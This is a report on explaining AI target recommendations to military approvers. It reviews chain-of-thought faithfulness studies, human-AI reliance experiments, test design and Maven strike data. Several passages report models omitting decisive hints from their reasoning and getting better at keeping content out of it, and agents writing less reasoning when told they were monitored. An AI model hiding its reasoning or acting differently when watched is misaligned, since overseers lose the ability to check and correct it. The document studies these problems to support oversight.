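| Which parts raised or lowered the score? | LIME | Do repeated runs agree? |
| How much did each input add? | SHAP | Compared with what? Do the inputs share a source? |
| Which fact, if wrong, would cancel the proposal? | Counterfactual | Does the screen list every such fact? |
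| What did similar cases turn out to be? | Past examples | Did someone confirm them, and do they include civilian objects? |
| Did snow or a shadow affect the label? | Concept-based explanation | Does the pattern really stand for that concept? |
| What is the exact rule? | Readable model | Is it about as accurate as the opaque alternative? |
| How likely is the label to be right? | Calibrated confidence | Do the confirmed results come from conditions like these? |
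| What else could this be? | Conformal prediction | Does the guarantee cover this label, in these conditions? |
| Is the evidence true and current? | None of these; show provenance | Who last checked it, and when? |

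## Explanations written by language models

Language models such as the chatbots Claude and Grok produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An operator can ask one "Why is this a rocket launcher?" and get a paragraph that reads like an analyst's note. The operator doesn't have to learn to read heat maps or SHAP bars, and can name any alternative and ask why the program did not choose it.

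Software calculates a heat map from a classifier's own numbers by a fixed procedure. A language model asked "why?" instead writes text that fits the question, so the approver will get a fluent reason whether or not that reason had anything to do with the label.

### Claude and Grok in the war with Iran

Little is public about what language models do in targeting. The reported totals of targets Claude suggested and strikes Grok contributed to in the war with Iran don't show what either model wrote about any one target. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike on the school at Minab. If Anthropic doesn't know, investigators will have to rely on whatever records the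 military kept.

A language model inside targeting software could summarize intelligence reports, draft ways of attacking a target, or rank the options. The approver needs to know what a summary left out, what a draft assumed, and why a ranking put one option below another. A model can write a plausible answer to all of these questions, so the approver has to judge each answer by the evidence for it.

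### Reasoning, justifications and readouts

Three different texts can look like "the model's reasons" on a screen:

- **Reasoning text**, also called chain of thought, is what the model writes before it answers.
- **A justification** is what the model writes afterward, when someone asks for its reasons.
- **A readout** is a translation into words of the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while it works.

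Operators may not see the original reasoning text. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that some suppliers release only a summary, which can drop the hedging and backtracking and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Suppose the model wrote, "These could be drainpipes, but the database lists this yard as a depot, so probably a launcher." A summary might read, "The tubes and the location indicate a launcher." The approver would lose both the doubt and the clue that the identification depended on the database.

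### The hint experiments

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's reasoning text includes what led to its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular option. If a model switched to that option when it saw the hint, the hint had presumably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning text mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, mentioned it 39 percent of the time.

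Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 models that anyone can download. They answered 498 questions, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. This rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models and also depended heavily on the hint.

| What the hint told the model | Share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
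|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The two hints that the models acknowledged least, their own earlier answer and the professor's opinion, have close equivalents in a targeting file. The first is like an old entry that calls the truck a launcher, and the second is like a note that the colonel suspects a launcher. An approver would want to know if the model had based its label on either one.

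Faithfulness scores depend on the test as well as on the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's version and 39 percent in Anthropic's. Young attributes the higher score to blunter hints, possible updates to the model, and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgment. A second method of judging the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6 percent instead of 69.7. A supplier that advertises "80 percent faithful" should have to say which hints it used and who judged the answers.

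The final answer usually reveals less than the reasoning. With a rough keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 percent of reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of final answers. For one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found a similar pattern in 10,506 cases. The hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 percent of them, and only in the answer in 0.5 percent. Young suggests that the models suppress the admission. A more mundane explanation is that final answers are short and nobody had asked for sources. Either way, a screen that shows only the final answer will often omit an influence that the model mentioned in its reasoning.

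These experiments show that reasoning text can omit a decisive cause, but the text can still be useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehavior far better than watching only its actions and outputs. An approver who reads "assuming the database is current" learns of an assumption worth checking, but can conclude very little when the text doesn't mention the database, because the model may have relied on it anyway.

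### Reasons given afterward

A user might then ask a model what would have changed its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models answer this question badly. By default, they tend to describe changes so large that the answer would obviously be different, such as replacing a truck with a bus. When pushed toward smaller changes, they more often describe ones that wouldn't reverse the answer.

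*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models produce better counterfactual self-explanations. Guiding the models with rationales made their explanations more concise and closer to what people would say, but less faithful. An approver therefore can't judge faithfulness by how sensible an explanation sounds.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested the kind of reason a ranked list needs by having small open models choose among several candidates and state what a rejected one lacked. One model's stated reason for rejecting a film was that its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about the death and asked again, the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of similar length did not have this effect.

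Across three models choosing among four candidates, supplying the fact a model had called missing changed choices more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57 (95 percent interval 1.54 to 8.26). The stated reasons therefore had some bearing on the choices. But the result did not repeat with three other models, and in a version with six candidates, even an irrelevant sentence attracted more choices when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate than to one the model had not mentioned. About 32 percent of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. Similarly, a model that ranks a missile lower because "the file gives no blast radius" may have overlooked that information in the file.

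An October 2025 study in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* found signs that language models can introspect on their internal states, so a model's justification need not be pure invention. But this ability works only some of the time, which is little help to an approver who can't tell whether it worked for a given target.

### Translating internal activity into words

A readout of a model's internal activity doesn't depend on the explanation the model writes. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, using what it calls natural language autoencoders. An autoencoder is normally trained to compress data and then rebuild the original from the compressed version. If the compressed version is a sentence, a good reconstruction shows that the sentence carries information about the activity, but not that this part of the activity caused the model's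 answer.

Another tool, the Jacobian lens, lists concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. It measures how much later numbers in the calculation would change if earlier ones changed slightly, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average. Their improved version mostly discards the groups of activity that give poor readouts and filters out spurious words. It was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they present this as an early result. An operator looking at an unfiltered list could not tell the spurious words from the real ones.

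Causal evidence requires changing a model's internal activity and seeing whether its answer changes. Li and colleagues did this with a model that looked for security flaws in computer code. They found a pattern of activity that indicated whether the model's reasoning had identified a flaw, but a simple program that used only the text was equally accurate. When they removed the pattern, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns. This evidence is suggestive but not strong (p = 0.051). For targeting, readouts of internal activity are currently more useful to testers, who can run such experiments, than to someone approving a strike. A military that rents a model would also need the supplier to give it access to the model's internals.

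### Models that need less written reasoning

The best reason to trust a model's reasoning text is that a hard problem may force the model to write out its work, just as someone who can't do long division in their head has to do it on paper. This reason gets weaker as models learn to solve harder problems without writing out the steps.

In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a study based partly on 25 interviews with experts. It concluded that current ways of overseeing models largely work but rest on foundations that are likely to erode. By December AISI's follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), had reported that many of these foundations were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

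In the clearest measurement, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models had managed at most about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* separately tested a wider range of tasks and estimated that the figure was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had previously forecast that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028.

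Time spent on math problems doesn't convert neatly into time spent on intelligence analysis, but an analyst typically needs minutes rather than days to decide from a short file whether a truck is a launcher. A model like Astra might well decide before writing anything, and its reasoning text would then be closer to a justification than a record of how it decided.

Models are also getting better at controlling their written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described their poor control as reassuring. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had found that this control can increase with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards, and with training on text that other models wrote. Better basic training and some design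 changes also improve models' ability to reason without writing out the steps. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent.

AISI also found recent models better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI had told the models to do this, so the test does not show how often they would do it unprompted. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. A program office should test a model under the same instructions it will have in the field, because telling it that an approver will read its reasoning may change what it writes.

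Anthropic has responded by putting more effort into readouts of models' internal activity. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that models now do more of their thinking without putting it into words, which makes it more urgent to inspect that activity directly. Anthropic already uses such tools in some of its monitors but does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

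### Answers that an approver can check

Approvers cannot assume that any of these texts reliably reports why a model proposed a target, so the screen should help them check the proposal without relying on the model's account of its own reasoning.

Every factual claim in an answer should link to the passage that supports it, and one click should open the passage and show its date. A link shows that a document supports the claim, but not that the model used the document. This is a minor problem for an approver, who mainly needs to know whether, for example, a truck is a launcher, but a serious one for an engineer trying to find the cause of a mistake. Links also don't reveal documents the model ignored, such as an analyst's note that a building is now a school. An answer with ten working links could leave out that note, so the approver still needs the separate search for evidence against the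 target.

The screen should also keep quotations apart from conclusions. "Vehicle with six tubes, 06:40" would appear as a quotation from a drone report, and "rocket launcher" as the model's inference. Ordinary software can verify that a quotation matches the source word for word, but "launchers seen in the yard" would pass that check even if the full sentence were "There were no launchers seen in the yard," so the approver needs the surrounding text. Claims that something is absent are harder to check because there is nothing to quote. For "no sign of civilian use", the screen should list which records the software searched and for what dates.

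A second language model may not reliably catch errors in the first one's explanations. Li and colleagues gave three OpenAI models code, another model's analysis of it and the correct answer, and had them vote on whether the analysis was correct. The models labeled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case they unanimously accepted a technical-sounding account of a memory error that could not happen. Under stricter instructions to quote evidence for each step, they labeled almost no analysis correct. A human expert with the same material agreed with the original human labels much more often than the models did.

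Running the model several times can expose an unstable answer. If seven of ten runs return "launcher" and three return "pipe truck", the approver should see that split rather than a polished paragraph from one of the seven. This test only works if the model's settings allow its answers to vary. Rastogi set the models to always pick the most likely next word, and all 1,264 repeats of an unchanged question produced the same choice. Such agreement is not evidence that the answer is right. Even with more varied settings, ten runs that use the same outdated entry may all make the same mistake.

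A deletion test, which reruns the model with one document missing each time, is more informative than the model's own explanation. For a file of 12 documents, the test takes 13 runs, including one with the whole file. If the answer changes to "pipe truck" only when the database entry is removed, the approver knows which document to verify, whatever reasons the model gave. The test fails when two documents repeat the same error, because removing either one leaves the other in place. The software should therefore group documents that share a source and remove them together.

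Finally, approvers should not judge how likely an answer is to be right by its wording, because a model can write "almost certainly" even when nobody has measured its accuracy. The screen could replace such phrases with a calibrated confidence level, or with "accuracy not measured" if nobody has checked. But this would hide any real doubt the model expressed, so the screen should still show the specific reason for the doubt, such as "the tubes could be drainpipes". When the supplier replaces the model with a new version, the old accuracy record no longer applies, and the display should return to "accuracy not measured" until testers have measured the new version.

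## Testing whether explanations improve operators' decisions

A faithful explanation can still lead an operator to the wrong decision. The operator may misread it, skip it, or find it so convincing that they stop examining the target themselves. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting recommendations when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. To find out whether an explanation helps, testers have to watch people use it on cases with known answers.

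### What to measure

Suppose an operator reviews 100 proposed targets without explanations and a similar 100 with them. In each set, 80 proposals are right and 20 are wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted (of 80) | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong proposals accepted (of 20) | 10 | 17 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 74 | 79 |
| d-prime | 0.84 | 0.61 |

A supplier could truthfully advertise that explanations raised accuracy from 74 to 79 percent, even though they also raised the number of attacks the operator approved on the wrong target from 10 to 17. The explanations made the operator agree with more of the proposals, and accuracy rose because most of the proposals were right.

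The last row measures how well the operator tells right proposals from wrong ones. It comes from signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar. Imagine that every proposal strikes the operator as more or less convincing, and that the operator accepts those above a certain bar. Right proposals are more convincing on average, but the two groups overlap, like two bell curves set partly on top of each other. d-prime is the distance between the centers of the curves, in standard deviations:

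d′ = z(share of right proposals accepted) − z(share of wrong proposals accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.80) is 0.84. Without explanations, d-prime is z(0.80) − z(0.50), or 0.84 − 0 = 0.84. With explanations, d-prime is z(0.95) − z(0.85), or 1.645 − 1.036 = 0.61. If d-prime were zero, the operator would be as likely to accept a wrong proposal as a right one.

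Most of the extra wrong approvals come from the operator's lower threshold for approval. If the operator had kept a d-prime of 0.84 and only lowered the threshold enough to approve 76 right proposals, they would also have approved about 16 wrong ones. The cause of the errors affects the remedy, because training or a stricter rule can raise an operator's threshold, while an explanation that makes right and wrong proposals harder to tell apart needs a new design.

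With explanations, operators reject 12 fewer correct proposals but approve 7 more wrong ones, so the explanations do more harm than good if a wrong approval is more than about 1.7 times (12/7) as bad as a wrong rejection. The ratio of harms is surely higher than that for a parked truck, which someone can look at again in ten minutes, but it may be lower for a missile flying toward a ship.

Accepting all 100 proposals without reading them would have produced 80 correct decisions, one more than the operator got right with explanations. Testers therefore need scores for the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. They also need the time per decision and the operator's workload. They often measure workload with NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration.

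### Explanations compared with a confidence figure

Many studies have reported that explanations make people more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found a common weakness in the studies they reviewed. The AI alone was more accurate than either people alone or people working with the AI, so anything that made people agree with the AI would have seemed to help. The researchers therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good.

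In one experiment, 1,626 online workers used an AI's advice to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI judged 84 percent of the reviews correctly and answered 65 percent of the logic questions correctly. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a short written argument.

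On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89 percent of the time, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer made no significant difference on any of the three tasks, and accuracy on the beer reviews was 88 percent. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, as in the worked example. On the book reviews, however, explanations made people about 5 percent more accurate when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes unaided.

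The researchers also tried explaining the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. This made people less likely to follow the AI in doubtful cases but did not significantly improve their accuracy, since someone who doubts the AI's answer still has to find the right one. But an approver who doubts that a truck is a launcher can refuse or ask for another drone pass without working out what the truck is, so showing the second-best label may help more in targeting than it did in this study.

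Bansal and colleagues set a demanding test by comparing explanations with calibrated confidence figures on the reviews. A buyer should ask for the same test, because an explanation that helps more than a bare label may add nothing to a good confidence figure, which takes less time to read. In the experiments on choosing between vehicle plans, however, explanations improved accuracy and confidence ratings made no difference. Those explanations let people rework the program's comparison of the plans for themselves, which a few highlighted words in a beer review do not.

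### Making people think first

An operator who sees the program's answer immediately may never form their own opinion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to prevent this. They showed online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75 percent of the meals. It suggested replacements and explained them with figures for carbohydrates and flavor.

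Some participants saw the explained suggestion at once. The researchers made each of the others think first by requiring them either to click to see the suggestion, to choose an answer before seeing it, or to wait 30 seconds for it. The results below cover 199 participants and give the share of answers in which they picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Made to think first |
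|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

People without AI answered correctly for about half of the meals that the AI got wrong. People who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately were correct for only 8 percent of them. Making people think first restored some of the lost accuracy and reduced the share who followed a wrong suggestion from 64 to 48 percent. The three methods of making them think first did not differ significantly.

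Thinking first did not raise people's accuracy across all the meals. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out in their work on overreliance that it also leads people to reject more good advice. That trade-off can be acceptable in targeting, and the delay can be small. A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 targets adds about eight person-hours. The experiment did not isolate the effect of the explanations, because no group saw the suggestions without them.

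When the AI was wrong, participants made the best decisions with the designs they liked and trusted least. Operators' satisfaction ratings are therefore poor evidence that an interface improves decisions, and could lead a buyer to choose the wrong one. These designs mostly helped people who said they enjoyed hard thinking.

### When an explanation makes checking easier

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the ease of agreeing with it, which could explain why explanations help in some experiments and not in others. On this account, many people will just agree if reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, but they will check if the explanation makes checking much easier.

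Five studies with 731 online participants used mazes to test whether explanations improve decisions. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time named one. The explanation was a highlighted path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the error.

The highlighted path reduced overreliance, the share of wrong AI answers that people accepted, in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but not in small or medium ones. Written directions ("left, left, up, right") worked no better than no explanation, because following them was nearly as tedious as solving the maze. When the path turned blue where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also made them check more.

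This theory accounts for much of the disagreement between the other experiments. Designers can apply it by asking how much work an explanation saves someone who wants to prove the program wrong. A link that opens the drone image at the six tubes saves the approver a search through the video. A paragraph about why the truck's profile resembles a launcher doesn't help, because the approver still has to find the image.

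The maze task makes explanations look more useful than they are, though, because every wrong answer came with visible proof that it was wrong. A real program that could detect that its path crossed a wall would have chosen another path. Targeting software cannot flag the error when it has mistaken drainpipes for launch tubes. It can flag problems it is able to check for, such as a building whose military use nobody has confirmed for three years, or two reports that rest on the same photograph.

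The Pentagon had already funded a large effort on these questions through DARPA, its advanced research agency, which ran a program on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. The program aimed to build systems that users could understand and trust to the right degree. Its teams developed explanation methods for autonomous machines and for analyzing images and other data, and tested them on users. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of reading an explanation could cancel the gain. The maze studies later found much the same.

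The retrospective also concluded that explanations help most when the AI is wrong, which seems to conflict with the beer-review results. The two findings can both be true if some explanations expose the AI's errors and others make them more convincing. In that case, averages across many kinds of explanation will hide the difference, and a program office cannot assume that the kind it uses will help operators catch errors.

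### Averages over hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations). But they did worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference, and the researchers suggested that future research examine other factors.

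The effect of pairing people with an AI depended most on which performed better alone. The pair outperformed both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the tasks used the same interface and an AI that was always 73 percent accurate. People identified 81 percent of birds correctly alone and 90 percent with the AI's help. When detecting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with help, less than the 73 percent they would have scored by accepting every AI answer. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

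In targeting, how well people can judge the software's proposals depends on what it is identifying. An analyst who recognizes launchers better than the software does probably also knows when to ignore it. But if the software sorts phone records better than any person can, the approver will have trouble telling good proposals from bad ones, with or without an explanation.

The same researchers have since automated this work with AI agents that find new experiments on generative AI, extract the numbers and update the averages (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). By October 26, 2026, the system had covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison.

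This time, people gained more from using AI, compared with working alone, when it provided explanations (p = 0.002). This doesn't necessarily reverse the 2024 finding, because explanations that merely made people agree more with an AI that outperformed them would also produce a larger gain over working alone. The analysis is also exploratory, and experiments that include explanations may differ from the others in ways that nobody has separated out. The clearer practical hint is that human-AI pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. In targeting, that could mean having software find vehicles and gather the records on them while a person decides what each vehicle is.

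### Soldiers, students and online workers

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task, which is closer to approving a strike than judging beer reviews is. Participants who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias leveled off among the most knowledgeable. The study compared people who already differed in what they knew, so it does not show how training would change a person's trust. If training soldiers produced the same pattern, a half-day introduction to a targeting program could leave them more likely to over-trust it than no training would.

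In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024), participants in two experiments saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They had to recall how one of the images had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they usually changed their answer, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, which is chance level. The images were gone by then, so participants could not check the robot's answer. The result is more alarming for an approver who has only a label and a few seconds than for one who can reopen the video.

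*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public, and finds that the military group had better calibrated views of AI and less automation bias. The paper presents this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and argues that training in decision-making can reduce the risk. Training is a plausible cause, but West Point also selects its cadets carefully, and they may have been less prone to automation bias before they arrived. The paper also warns that senior leaders can make bad decisions about how their organizations use AI.

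None of these experiments tested explanations on people whose job is targeting, so applying the results to them is an inference. Expertise should help, because people who are good at a task are better at overruling the AI. *AutoAnalysis* also found that online workers gained less from AI than other participants, although the 2024 analysis found no such difference. Higher stakes should help too, if 50 cents was enough to make people check a maze.

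Other differences, however, could make targeting officers more likely than the participants in these experiments to accept a wrong proposal. The participants were not at the end of a 12-hour shift or working for a colonel who wanted the list by noon, and a wrong rejection did not expose their friends to rocket fire. Many of them learned during training whether their answers were right, while an officer who approves a strike on a truck may never find out what it was carrying. The percentages from these experiments therefore can't tell us how often a targeting officer will accept a wrong proposal. The finding that people use explanations that make checking easy and ignore the rest is more likely to apply to targeting, because fatigue and time pressure make any extra effort harder.

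### A test for a targeting screen

The Pentagon's guidance calls for tests with people. In May 2024 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) announced four frameworks for testing AI, covering the model, human-systems integration (how well people and the system work together), integration with other systems, and operational use. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on testing during development, lists human-systems integration, calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the areas to test and warns that neglecting them leads to costly rework. A program office could apply this guidance to a targeting screen in five steps.

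1. **Choose the users.** They should be people who will do the job, with the training they will really get, including new arrivals as well as the enthusiasts who helped design the software. Engineers from the supplier know too much about its weak points.

2. **Set a real task.** Operators should approve, refuse or ask for more information, using recorded cases whose truth investigators have since established. Asking them to predict what the program will output is a poor substitute. Buçinca and colleagues warn that such tasks make explanations look better than they are, because they force people to pay attention.

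3. **Seed errors.** The set should include the mistakes that matter: drainpipes labeled as tubes, a headquarters that has become a clinic, two reports from one source. Some wrong proposals should come with persuasive explanations, and some right ones with weak explanations, so that operators cannot pass by judging the prose.

4. **Apply time pressure.** Operators should work at the planned pace, then at twice that pace, with radio traffic in the background and some sessions late in a shift. A screen that works only at leisure will fail on the first day of a war.

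5. **Measure against a standard set beforehand.** The office should record right and wrong acceptances, d-prime, time and workload, and a commander should have said in advance how many wrong approvals are too many.

If half the proposals in a test are seeded with errors, operators will become suspicious of everything and look more careful than they will be in the field. If only one in 100 is wrong, as it might be with a good program, an operator has to review 2,000 proposals to see 20 wrong ones, which takes 33 hours at a minute each. A sensible compromise is to compare screens in short sessions with many errors, then test the best one in a few long sessions with few errors.

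Small tests can also mislead because, with only 20 wrong proposals, one operator's measured d-prime could easily be 0.84 one day and 0.61 the next by chance. To detect a real drop of that size reliably, the office would need about 40 operators, each reviewing 100 proposals with explanations and 100 without, and more if the operators differ in skill. Half of them should start with explanations and half without, so that practice does not favor either screen.

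The office should compare at least three screens: one with the label alone, one that adds calibrated confidence and dated evidence, and one that also explains the program's reasoning. If operators do as well with the second as with the third, the explanation takes up their time without improving their decisions. This test would also suit the reviews that Directive 3000.09 requires before fielding.

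### US strikes in Somalia after Maven

Laboratory tests cannot show what happens to civilians when a force starts using such software. The journalist Namir Shabibi tried to find out from strike records in *Maven's dawn* (2026), published on November 18, 2026, as part of a joint project of Airwars and The Intercept. He compares the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when the software reached US special forces at Baledogle Airbase in Somalia, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures.

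| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the additional deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a higher toll per strike. The change from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 is weaker evidence than it looks, because if it means about 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153, chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time.

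Maven's developers intended it to lead to more strikes by finding more targets faster. But the rules for strikes also changed in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, when President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who headed US special operations in Africa at the time, told the outlet that the burden of proof for targeting someone had changed dramatically. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military made more use of contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the toll of each.

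The looser rules took effect partway through the "before" period, so comparing the months between March and December 2017 with the months that followed would be more informative. The rules would be roughly constant across that comparison, but there would be few strikes to count.

The counts are also uncertain. Airwars works from local reports and grades an incident "fair" if two or more credible sources report it and US forces were probably active nearby. Its archived page *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths for incidents that are fair or confirmed, and 5 deaths that US forces accept. Yet the two minimums in Shabibi's analysis add up to 104 for four years alone. Either Airwars has revised its figures, or the analysis includes reports with weaker support. An article on the Somali news site Hiiraan Online argues that trackers can attribute other forces' strikes to the United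 States, though its examples come from 2024.

The largest gap is that nobody outside the military knows which strikes used Maven. The software may have contributed to most of the 153 or to very few. Shabibi acknowledges that the Pentagon's secrecy makes it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The headline in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), is accurate about the timing but easy to misread as a claim about the cause. Shabibi concludes more carefully that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. That conclusion is fair, and it leaves the burden of proof with those who say Maven did.

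The article contains no response from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology is critical to deterring wars and protecting civilians, but the quoted statement contains no figures. The Pentagon could settle much of the matter by disclosing whether the software proposed the target of each strike and what investigators later found there.

Shabibi describes one attack in which Maven's role is known, from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Near the village of Barisha, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm laborers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. The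 software correctly detected a vehicle, but public accounts do not describe what, if anything, the commander's screen showed about who was in it.

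## Whether explanation should limit how much autonomy is allowed

Suppose a program office tests its targeting screen and finds that approvers accept wrong proposals almost as often as right ones, and that better explanations have not helped. The office must decide whether the armed forces may still use the system with a person approving each target, or the lack of a usable explanation should limit what the system may do.

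### The argument for a limit

The argument has three steps:

1. Armed forces may let a program propose targets for approval because a person judges each proposal before anyone fires.
2. Nobody can judge a proposal without reasons to think it right or wrong.
3. So if a system cannot give the approver usable reasons, armed forces should not run it on approval alone.

Approval has some value even when the approver has no idea why the program chose a target. Such an approver can still call off a strike on a truck when a school bus pulls up beside it. A critic could use this to dispute the first step of the argument, but the approver is only exercising a veto, which doesn't help establish that the truck is a rocket launcher.

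The second step depends on what "reasons" means. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) holds that people must understand how an AI system makes its decisions to control it. That is too strong, because an approver can often verify a truck by drone without knowing why the program chose it, but can't verify a man this way when the program suspects him because of his phone contacts. The argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that approval alone is not enough when the approver has neither usable reasons from the program nor another way to check the target in the time available.

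The rule also needs a test of whether an explanation is usable, because otherwise a supplier could comply by filling the screen with text. A trial that checks whether people catch planted errors would work. Some systems might pass it by showing evidence marked with its date, without explaining the program's reasoning. The limit on autonomy would then depend on whether people can judge the proposals, and explanation would matter only as far as it helps them do so.

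### What to do with a system that fails

The office could return the selection of targets to people. The program would still search the video and gather records, but an analyst would build the case for each target from the original sources. This would lose much of the labor savings the software was supposed to provide. Giving the operator a list to choose from would take less work, but it would not help someone who cannot judge unexplained proposals, since every target on the list may be misidentified.

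It could also restrict the setting. Approval might remain acceptable for warships far from any shipping lane, where an approver can check the label by other means and a mistake is unlikely to kill civilians.

For some tasks neither option works, and the office would have to forbid the use. A program that infers who is a militant cannot be restricted to areas without civilians, because the people it assesses live among them. Investigators could still treat its output as a lead, as long as nobody proposes a person for attack until other evidence supports the program's inference.

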